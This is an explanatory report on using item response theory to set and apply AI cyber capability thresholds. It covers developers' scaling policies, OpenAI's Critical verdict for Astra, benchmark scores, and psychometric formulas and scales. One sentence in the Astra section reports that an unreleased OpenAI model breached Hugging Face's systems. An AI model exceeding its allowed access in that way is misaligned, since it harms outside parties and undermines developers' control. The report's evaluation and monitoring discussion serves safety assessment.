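# Setting Cyber Capability Thresholds for AI with Item Response Theory

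## Cyber capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability at which an AI developer has promised to add safeguards or withhold the model. Developers describe the level in words, but the evidence that a model has reached it is largely test scores, so someone has to decide which scores meet that description. Examining boards face much the same problem when they decide what mark shows that a candidate is fit to practise nursing, and specialists in educational and psychological testing have developed methods for it. A prominent one is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that relate a test-taker's chance of solving a problem to the test-taker's ability and the problem's difficulty.

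Scaling policies are developers' published commitments to add safeguards, or to hold back, when their models reach stated capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had such a policy by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. The policy paired capability levels with required safeguards and committed the company to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies in their AI laws.

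### How the thresholds read

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automatically running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems set up to resist attack) or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can develop working exploits for zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

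An early online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized this wording, calling the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold extremely high. It added that models might help human hackers a great deal before they automated anything.

Google DeepMind's threshold, "cyber uplift level 1", concerns how much a model helps attackers. Uplift is the advantage a person gains from a model over other available tools. A model reaches the threshold when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading developers, gives this wording as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum finds that its members' policies repeatedly describe two kinds of model, one that lets people with little expertise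 mount sophisticated attacks and one that carries out attacks from start to finish on its own.

Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July 2026, covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyber. The Forum's comparison does list a cyber entry for Anthropic, but the wording comes from a version of the policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with Californian law. In April 2026 it also limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work. According to *Section 1*, a third-party digest of the model's system card (the document in which a developer publishes test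 results for a model), cyber ability drove that decision and the scaling policy did not require it. The decision may be sensible, but outsiders have no written standard to check it against.

### What the tests can show

The smallest cyber tests are capture-the-flag problems, a format from hacking competitions. The solver must find a weakness in an isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. A computer can grade each problem pass or fail, and a set can range from beginner's exercises to very hard problems. Scores can rise quickly. On one such exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

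The weakness of these problems is how much they differ from real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the model receives an explicit objective, whereas a real attacker works under ambiguous conditions, and that the model may have seen published solutions during training. The scaffold, the program that supplies a model with tools, prompts and retries, also varies from company to company, so a score of 76% at one company may not indicate the same capability as 76% at another.

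Exploit-development benchmarks test skills closer to those in the thresholds because they use flaws in real software. In ExploitBench, for example, the model must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, so success is evidence of a skill explicitly named in the policies. But other people have already found these vulnerabilities, and finding them may be harder than exploiting them. The vulnerabilities are also public, so the model may have been trained on descriptions of them, a problem evaluators call contamination.

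A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a system must complete a multi-step attack. Evaluators use ranges to see whether a model can plan, carry what it learns from one step to the next, and recover when a step fails. Short problems require less of each of these skills. Ranges often have no defenders, though, so success in one may overstate what the model could do against a company that monitors its network. They also yield few separate results, because repeated attempts on the same network still test the model on only that network.

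Human uplift studies measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or with ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare the two groups. This is the most direct evidence available of whether a model has reached a threshold like Google DeepMind's. It is much less relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns what a model does without human intervention. These studies are also slower than automatic benchmarks because they need enough participants to detect a difference.

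Developers supplement all of these tests with red-teaming, in which security experts probe a model by hand. Unlike a fixed test, red-teaming lets experts follow up surprising results, and they can test the model on real, current software. They report their results as a set of findings, and two teams seldom look in the same places. IRT needs many problems, each with its own result, and capture-the-flag sets and exploit benchmarks provide these much more readily than ranges or expert reports do.

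### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, staff run automated tests for which the company has set "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff can add "deep dives", such as red-teaming or evaluations by outside organisations. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-departmental group of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more evidence. The company's leadership makes the final decision. The indicative thresholds inform the verdict but do not settle it, because it also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

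The largest trial of this procedure so far came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in February. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development whose predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, was High. OpenAI based this on internal results from the preceding few days and on expert assessments, and published no scores. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

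Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as "preliminary" and announced a revision of the framework. Astra was only part of the reason for the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The declaration on 1 September rested on the same two conditions as the 2025 text.

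OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the company worried about contamination, it built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT‑5.6 Sol on this set with far fewer output tokens (the units of text a model produces), and it also discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during the test. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found zero-days and combined them into working exploits that gave it control of the machine. OpenAI concluded from the investigation as a whole that Astra met the threshold.

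*Path to Astra* puts only one of the scores in its text, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, reproduces more of OpenAI's figures:

| Test | GPT‑5.6 Sol | Astra | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% | 21.5 |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% | 27.5 |
| ExploitGym (exploit development) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 |

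OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT‑6 Astra. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) restated the Critical finding more plainly: given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction.

The verdict had considerable practical consequences. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate defensive work at first. Wrongly classifying a model as Critical would impose these burdens unnecessarily, while missing a Critical model would leave its dangerous abilities under weaker protection.

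### No rule from score to threshold

OpenAI did not state in any of these announcements what rule it used to get from the results to a "Critical" rating. The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least relevant result, because that test covers known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. On the newer flaws, Astra scored 39% and GPT‑5.6 Sol, a High model, scored 11.5%. OpenAI published no indicative threshold for either test, so it is unclear whether a score of 25%, for example, would have been enough. The expert findings bear directly on the threshold, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires "many" systems, a number OpenAI has not specified.

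This does not make the verdict wrong. Working exploits against current, well-defended software are about the strongest evidence possible, and the company cautiously tightened its controls while it was still unsure. But someone who accepts every reported result still cannot derive the verdict from them, or tell how much weaker the results would have had to be for Astra to remain at High. The next model near a threshold may well be a less obvious case.

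The Frontier Model Forum recommends an approach much like OpenAI's. It argues that a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive, so developers should weigh the cumulative evidence from several kinds of test. It suggests checking whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, extending its access within a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. But the Forum concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough, how to define "significantly", or how performance on tests translates into risk. Its members also share few tests. The Forum's partial list of benchmarks they cite has nine entries, and only one company cites each of seven of them. Three companies cite each of the other two, which are Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a test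 of general software engineering.

Outside reviewers have been harsher. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, either numerical or qualitative. The reviewers want each company to name measurable indicators of risk and tie a level of each indicator to a required level of protection.

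Their scores reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring took some judgement. Still, the finding about thresholds closely fits the Astra case. It also matters legally, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

Writing a pass mark into the policy would require tests specified in advance, which Anthropic gave up in October 2024. According to the policy's change log, predefined tests may miss new risks or signal danger too early, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In the current version, Anthropic similarly admits that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide. But relying on judgement also has drawbacks. In February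 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What a testing specialist would ask

A percentage score combines a system's ability with the difficulty of the tasks. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, treats the two separately. A task is one test problem with its own pass or fail result; psychometricians call it an item. Ability is the quantity that makes a system more or less likely to succeed at tasks of a certain kind, and evaluators have to infer it from results because they can't observe it directly. A task's difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of solving it. Astra scored 100% on one set of exploit tasks and 39% on a newer set. It is unlikely to have two levels of skill; the newer tasks were harder for it, either because they are harder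 in themselves or because its training had helped it with the older ones. Until somebody has measured the difficulty of both sets, evaluators can't learn much about Astra's ability from either percentage.

Any such estimate carries measurement error, the gap between a test result and the system's true capability. The newer set has 20 flaws, so each counts for five percentage points. If OpenAI had picked 20 others of the same sort, Astra's 39% could easily have been ten points higher or lower with no change in the model. More tasks would reduce this error, but not the error that arises when evaluators fail to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use.

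The test scores lack a cut score, the point on a measurement scale at or above which a system counts as having reached the capability threshold. Statistics alone cannot determine that point, and in professional examinations a panel of experts commonly sets it. Suppose such a panel had equated Critical with solving 45% of tasks like the newer 20. A result of 39% with an error of ten points would then be inconclusive, and OpenAI would need a rule for handling a model that might be on either side of the cut score.

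Anthropic's objection to fixed tests has less force against this kind of scheme. Unlike a pass mark on a particular test, a cut score on an ability scale could remain usable after the tasks that first defined it are retired, provided that someone can place new tasks on the same scale. It is unclear whether this would work for AI systems, because the methods were developed for large numbers of human examinees, who resemble one another far more than a language model resembles a person, or perhaps even another language model.

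The question is whether methods from human testing would make decisions like the one about Astra more reliable. Here, a verdict is reliable if separate groups of assessors would reach it from the same results and a fresh set of comparable tasks would not overturn it. A verdict could meet both conditions and still be wrong if the tasks leave out the kinds of attack that the threshold is about.

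## How item response theory turns task results into an ability estimate

Item response theory starts from a table with one row for each system and one column for each task. Each cell records whether the system solved the task. Any AI evaluation produces such a table, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement. For Cybench, the table has 40 columns, one for each capture-the-flag problem. A row usually stands for a model together with its scaffold, since the scaffold also affects the results.

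Many tables have empty cells, and the gaps are rarely random. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming test with results for 72 models on 1,055 problems. Only 88.8% of the cells are full, because the older models attempted earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, so the gaps are related to the ability the test is meant to measure. Cyber evaluations develop similar gaps when evaluators retire an easy test or lack time to run every test on a new model.

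### Why a plain average misleads

An average score doesn't account for which tasks each system attempted. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) illustrates this with two systems. One has an ability of 2.0 and attempts only hard tasks, with an average difficulty of 1.0. The other has an ability of −0.5 and attempts only easy tasks, with an average difficulty of −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the average difficulty of its tasks, so each solves about 73% of them, and they would tie on a leaderboard. If both attempted a task of difficulty 1.0, the first would have about a 73% chance of solving it and the second about 18%.

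IRT can separate these two systems only if other systems have attempted tasks from both sets. A third system that solves most of the easy tasks and few of the hard ones provides evidence that the sets differ in difficulty, so the model gives a higher ability estimate for success on the hard set. In his simulations, Kang required at least two tasks per system and at least three systems per task.

Kang used simulation because only invented systems have a known true ranking. In one of his four cases, eight simulated security products faced six types of attack, with results for 67% of the possible pairs. A weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best one faced mostly hard attacks. Ranking the products by average score put the second-best product fifth and gave a correlation of 0.809 with the true ranking, where 1 means an identical order. A two-parameter IRT model recovered the exact order,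 and its correlation with the true ranking was at least 0.996 in all four cases.

Kang then varied the share of missing results and the spread of task difficulty over 150 combinations. When the missing results depended on difficulty, the average's correlation fell as both increased, reaching 0.24 at the extreme. The IRT model's correlation never fell below 0.993. Random gaps lowered the average's correlation much less, to 0.77 at worst. When every system had attempted every task, the average ranked systems well whatever the spread of difficulty.

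These results probably make IRT look better than it is. Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter model that he then fitted to them, and each security product had 500 trials against each type of attack it faced. Few evaluators could run that many attempts at a long cyber task. A correlation between rankings is also a lenient test of a method for setting thresholds. A method can rank every system correctly and still place all of them too low on the scale, so a dangerous model could pass as safe.

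Real systems may also lack the single ability that Kang simulated. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran several models on two cyber tests. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost the same on CVE-Bench, at 66.7% and 65.6%, but 46.9% and 73.5% on Cybench. An evaluator with only the CVE-Bench result for Opus 4 would think it about as able as GPT-5. An IRT estimate based on that result would be wrong in the same way, because IRT corrects for how hard the attempted tasks were but not for a system's weakness at other kinds of task.

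### The formulas

The two-parameter model gives the chance P that a system solves a task:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, P is one half. The task's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around the task's difficulty. A system whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty solves it 73% of the time when a = 1 and 88% of the time when a = 2. When a = 2, a system one unit below solves it 12% of the time.

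Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale but have discriminations of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the first benchmark and from 25% to 72% on the second. The second benchmark is much better at separating models near 145, but an evaluator learns little from it about models far above or below that level, since they all score close to 100% or 0%.

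The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives every task the same discrimination, normally 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, P/(1 − P), is θ − b. Ability is therefore measured in logits, the units of log-odds. A system one logit above another has 2.72 times the odds of solving any given task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that the number of tasks a system solves contains all the information that its results give about its ability. Two systems that each solve 12 of the same 20 tasks get the same estimate, even if they solve different ones.

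The two-parameter model has neither property. The gap between two systems in log-odds is the task's discrimination, a, times the difference in their abilities, so it varies from task to task, and solving a task with high discrimination counts more. This model fits more closely when some tasks separate strong systems from weak ones better than others do. But it requires estimating a second number for every task, which is hard when only a few models have attempted the task.

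Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter, c, for the chance that a system with very little ability guesses correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, the guessing parameter c might be about 0.25. A system whose ability equals the question's difficulty would then succeed 62.5% of the time, rather than 50%. This matters for multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, including knowledge of cyberattacks. It seldom matters for tasks in which a system must do something, such as those in Cybench, where the chance of producing the hidden text by luck is practically zero. The parameter would matter for such tasks if a faulty grader accepted wrong answers, but repairing the grader would be better.

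### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formulas. If an analyst adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predicted probabilities stay the same, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. In the two-parameter model, the data cannot determine the unit either, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations changes no prediction. In the Rasch model, setting the common discrimination to 1 fixes the unit as the logit, but the analyst must still choose where to put zero.

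Analysts commonly anchor the scale by setting the average ability or the average difficulty to zero. Epoch AI instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else relative to them. Those two scores have no margin of error because Epoch AI defined them. The Stanford AIMS Lab treats differences in ability as meaningful, but not ratios. A model that scores 150 is not 15% more able than one that scores 130, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

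A developer that writes a threshold such as "ability of 2.0" into its policy therefore also has to specify which tasks or reference systems define the scale. Otherwise, it could later refit the scale with a different zero, and a model that had been above the threshold could fall below it even though the model hadn't changed.

### A worked example

Suppose earlier testing found that five tasks have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that each has a discrimination of 1. A new system solves the three easiest and fails the other two. The usual estimate of its ability is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes these results most probable. In the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number, here three.

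An analyst can find the ability estimate by trial and error. The five chances of success add up to 2.5 at an ability of 0, which is below the target of 3, and to 3.33 at an ability of 1, which is above it. They add up to 3 at an ability of about 0.59, which is the estimate.

The next step is to find out how precise this estimate is. A task's information measures how much its result narrows down the ability of the system:

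information = a² P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the system has an even chance. A task that the system is almost certain to solve has little information, because its success surprises nobody. Discrimination enters as a square, so at an even chance a task with a = 2 is worth four tasks with a = 1. The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error, the typical size of the error in the ability estimate, follows from the total:

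standard error = 1 / √(total information)

| Difficulty | Result | Chance of success at ability 0.59 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | solved | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| −1 | solved | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0 | solved | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 1 | failed | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 2 | failed | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Total | 3 solved | 3.00 | 0.83 |

The standard error is one divided by the square root of 0.83, or about 1.10. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −1.6 to 2.7. With five tasks the formula is only a rough guide, but the interval would still be wide under a more exact method. At the bottom of that range the system would solve the hardest task 3% of the time, and at the top 68%.

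This estimate is too uncertain to base a threshold decision on. Suppose the cut score were 1.5. The system's estimate of 0.59 is below it, but by less than one standard error. Solving one more task would have raised the estimate to 1.93, above the cut score. If a developer looked only at the estimates, its decision to impose safeguards would depend on a single task result. In Astra's case, those safeguards used a good deal of OpenAI's computing power and caused some delay.

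Adding tasks reduces the error slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Reducing it to 0.3 at the same ability would take about 67 tasks with this spread of difficulty, or 45 if all of them were at the system's own level. Concentrating tasks near the cut score is therefore more efficient than including many that every plausible model will solve or fail. If a system solves all five tasks, its maximum-likelihood ability estimate is infinite.

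The formula also treats the five difficulties as exact. In practice, an analyst estimates them from the same kind of table, often together with the abilities, so they have errors too. Epoch AI accounts for this by fitting abilities, difficulties and discriminations together with Bayesian methods, which start from a stated range of plausible values, called a prior, and update it with the data. Its priors for ability and difficulty are deliberately wide, from −50 to 50 before rescaling. It includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose results contain very little information.

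### How CAISI builds its cyber scale

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and Chinese models. In December 2025 it still reported a separate percentage for each benchmark. When CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it combined the benchmarks with the Rasch model. It published the results in May and said it chose that version because it is simple and predicts results well.

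CAISI presents the abilities as scores similar to chess ratings, which it calls "IRT-estimated Elo". The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the Elo system uses the Rasch formula, with an opponent's strength in place of a task's difficulty. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so one logit is about 174 points. A gain of 200 points multiplies the odds by 3.16, which is 1.15 logits. In May CAISI rounded this to a tripling of the odds, which would be 1.10 logits.

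On the overall scale, which covers five subjects including cyber, CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, with 95% intervals of 27 or 28 points either side. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. The interval in the five-task example would extend about 370 points either side, which is too wide to distinguish even these two models with any confidence.

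CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems, and used the Rasch model to estimate from those results that DeepSeek would have solved 32% of the whole set. This is a sound way to save money if the Rasch model fits, but the 32% is partly a prediction rather than a fully measured score.

For cyber, CAISI fits a separate scale. According to the appendices to the CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, it draws on four benchmarks:

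- CTF-Archive, the 285 capture-the-flag problems
- ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine
- Cybench and CVE-Bench, two older tests whose past results remain in the data

CAISI omits some details that a reader would need to check the scale. It reports 95% intervals for individual models but does not explain how it calculated them, and it states no priors. It also does not explain how it reconciled ExploitBench, which awards partial credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, with the Rasch model in the appendix, which allows only success or failure. More advanced achievements generally build on simpler ones, so if CAISI counted each achievement as a separate task, the results would not be independent and the intervals would be too narrow.

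In the overall scale it published in May, CAISI gave every benchmark within a subject equal weight. If it does the same for cyber, one ExploitBench flaw will count about seven times as much as one CTF-Archive problem, because ExploitBench has fewer items. This is defensible because it stops the largest benchmark from dominating. But the weights then partly determine what "cyber ability" means, and the simple formula for the standard error no longer applies.

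NIST has argued for stating such models explicitly. In a 2026 report covering 22 language models and three benchmarks, it found that a related family of statistical models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than methods that do not use such models, and gave useful estimates of task difficulty.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. On the cyber scale, CAISI found it similar to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time. The newer American models did better on both of the current benchmarks:

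| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview on one benchmark and trails it by 16 points on the other. A single ability score averages over this difference. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar split for GLM-5.2, which it placed level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks that test particular skills, but only level with the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges.

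The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and its position on the cyber scale depends on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider interval than the other models.

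The information formula gives an idea of how much precision they lost. If the 41 flaws had been plain pass-or-fail tasks with a discrimination of 1 and one attempt each, their total information could not have exceeded 10.25, so the 95% interval would have extended at least 106 points either side of the estimate. Adding the 285 CTF-Archive problems could have cut that to about 38 points. Partial credit makes the real figures somewhat different, but the loss of precision is still substantial. A score based entirely on exploiting known flaws in one piece of software may also be wrong about a model's general cyber ability, and the interval does not reflect that error.

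The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level of success, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark a few weeks before, with a standard error of 0.9 points. A standard error covers only chance variation under fixed conditions, and the three-point difference is larger than that error would suggest, so something in the set-up probably changed between the two assessments.

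Epoch AI also has a cyber scale, built from a larger pool. *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks to its general index and obtains 90% intervals by repeatedly resampling each model's results. The leading open-weight model on this scale is GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. But Epoch AI rescales its cyber scores to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, and warns against using them to study long-term progress. The scores can show that one model is ahead of another, but they would be a poor basis for a fixed cut score because cyber ability could grow faster than general ability for years without the scores showing it.

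### Ability and danger

These findings compare models with one another. GLM-5.2 is about as able as Opus 4.6, and Kimi K3 is somewhat more able than GLM-5.2. The calculation doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, its unit describes the odds of solving test tasks, and the table includes no data about attacks on real organisations.

A good fit between the model and the data would not fill this gap. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that results can fit the Rasch model perfectly while measuring something other than what the tester intended, such as how much of the test a system has memorised. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, treats measuring capability as the first building block of a risk assessment and converting raw results into capability levels as a separate task.

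In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI judged the model able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They based this judgement on a 32-step cyber range, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts, and on their knowledge of how the range differs from a real network, rather than on the ability scale. To turn an ability estimate into a threshold decision, someone must similarly judge that a system at a given point on the scale could do what the policy describes and that a system below that point could not.

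## Stating what is tested: model, tools, token budget and attempts

The test-taker in an AI evaluation is a combination of a model, the scaffold and tools around it, a token budget, a number of attempts and a safeguard setting. Evaluators choose everything except the model, and each choice can change the results. The ability θ in the item response formulas describes the whole combination that produced a row of the table. A model ability of 1.2 therefore has no definite meaning until somebody states the rest of the combination, and neither does a threshold of 1.2.

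Even the model's name may not be specific enough. UK AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one was the first system to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, including one that no system had solved before.

The safeguard setting affects a model's score because a refusal counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a service in which approved defenders use GPT‑5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted to their work, so the same model can do more for them than for an ordinary customer. For a threshold decision, evaluators should test with the safeguards off, because the safeguards could otherwise keep a model below the threshold that is supposed to trigger them.

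### How much of a score belongs to the scaffold

The most detailed evidence on scaffolds comes from coding tests rather than cyber tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the same model's score varied by up to 29.8 percentage points between scaffolds. That is more than the spread among the top thirty entries. The best scaffold for one model was not always the best for another.

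Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended the Rasch model to such data by giving each language model one ability and each scaffold another, then adding the two. Their method can predict the results of a combination that nobody has run, provided that the model and the scaffold each appear elsewhere in the data. But a plain sum cannot represent a scaffold that suits one model better than another. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, therefore added a third term:

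log-odds of success = μ(model) + γ(scaffold) + δ(pair) − b

The system's ability θ is the sum of the first three terms, and b is the task's difficulty as before. The pair effect δ is the part of θ that remains after subtracting the model's usual effect and the scaffold's usual effect. Bulut estimated how much each of the three terms varies across systems, which gives each term's share of the total variation in ability. The data were 166 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a system carries out in a computer terminal.

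| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is not trustworthy, because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold. If a strong model appears only in a scaffold that hosts no other model, it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the performance is due to the model and how much to the scaffold, so the split depends on the statistical assumptions. Bulut therefore kept only runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold hosts at least two models. That left ten models and ten scaffolds, so the 14% is imprecise, with an interval from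 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench figure of 8% is more precise, with an interval from 4% to 14%.

Scaffolds can still matter for thresholds. The shares depend on which models are in the data, and the model's share will always be large on a leaderboard that mixes weak and strong models. In logits, the standard deviation of the scaffold effect was about 0.92 in the crossed SWE-bench runs and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. A scaffold one standard deviation better would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to 72% on SWE-bench and 62% on Terminal-Bench. A developer near a threshold is usually comparing a few models of similar ability, and the choice of scaffold could account for much more of the difference among those.

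The pair effect was small on average but sometimes large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. Bulut also found that repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than measurement error could explain. Naming the scaffold is evidently not enough, since versions, prompts and retry rules can change while the name stays the same.

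The model and the scaffold could contribute in different proportions to cyber results, for instance if success depends more on specialised tools. Published cyber trends often mix the two effects, as the full SWE-bench data do. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows success on its hard tasks rising from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that autumn, but the scaffolding changed along with the models. Separating the two effects would require running several models in several scaffolds on the same cyber tasks.

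### What a larger token budget buys

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write while working on a task, including its reasoning. The token budget is the usual measure of inference compute, the computing power a system uses during the test. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

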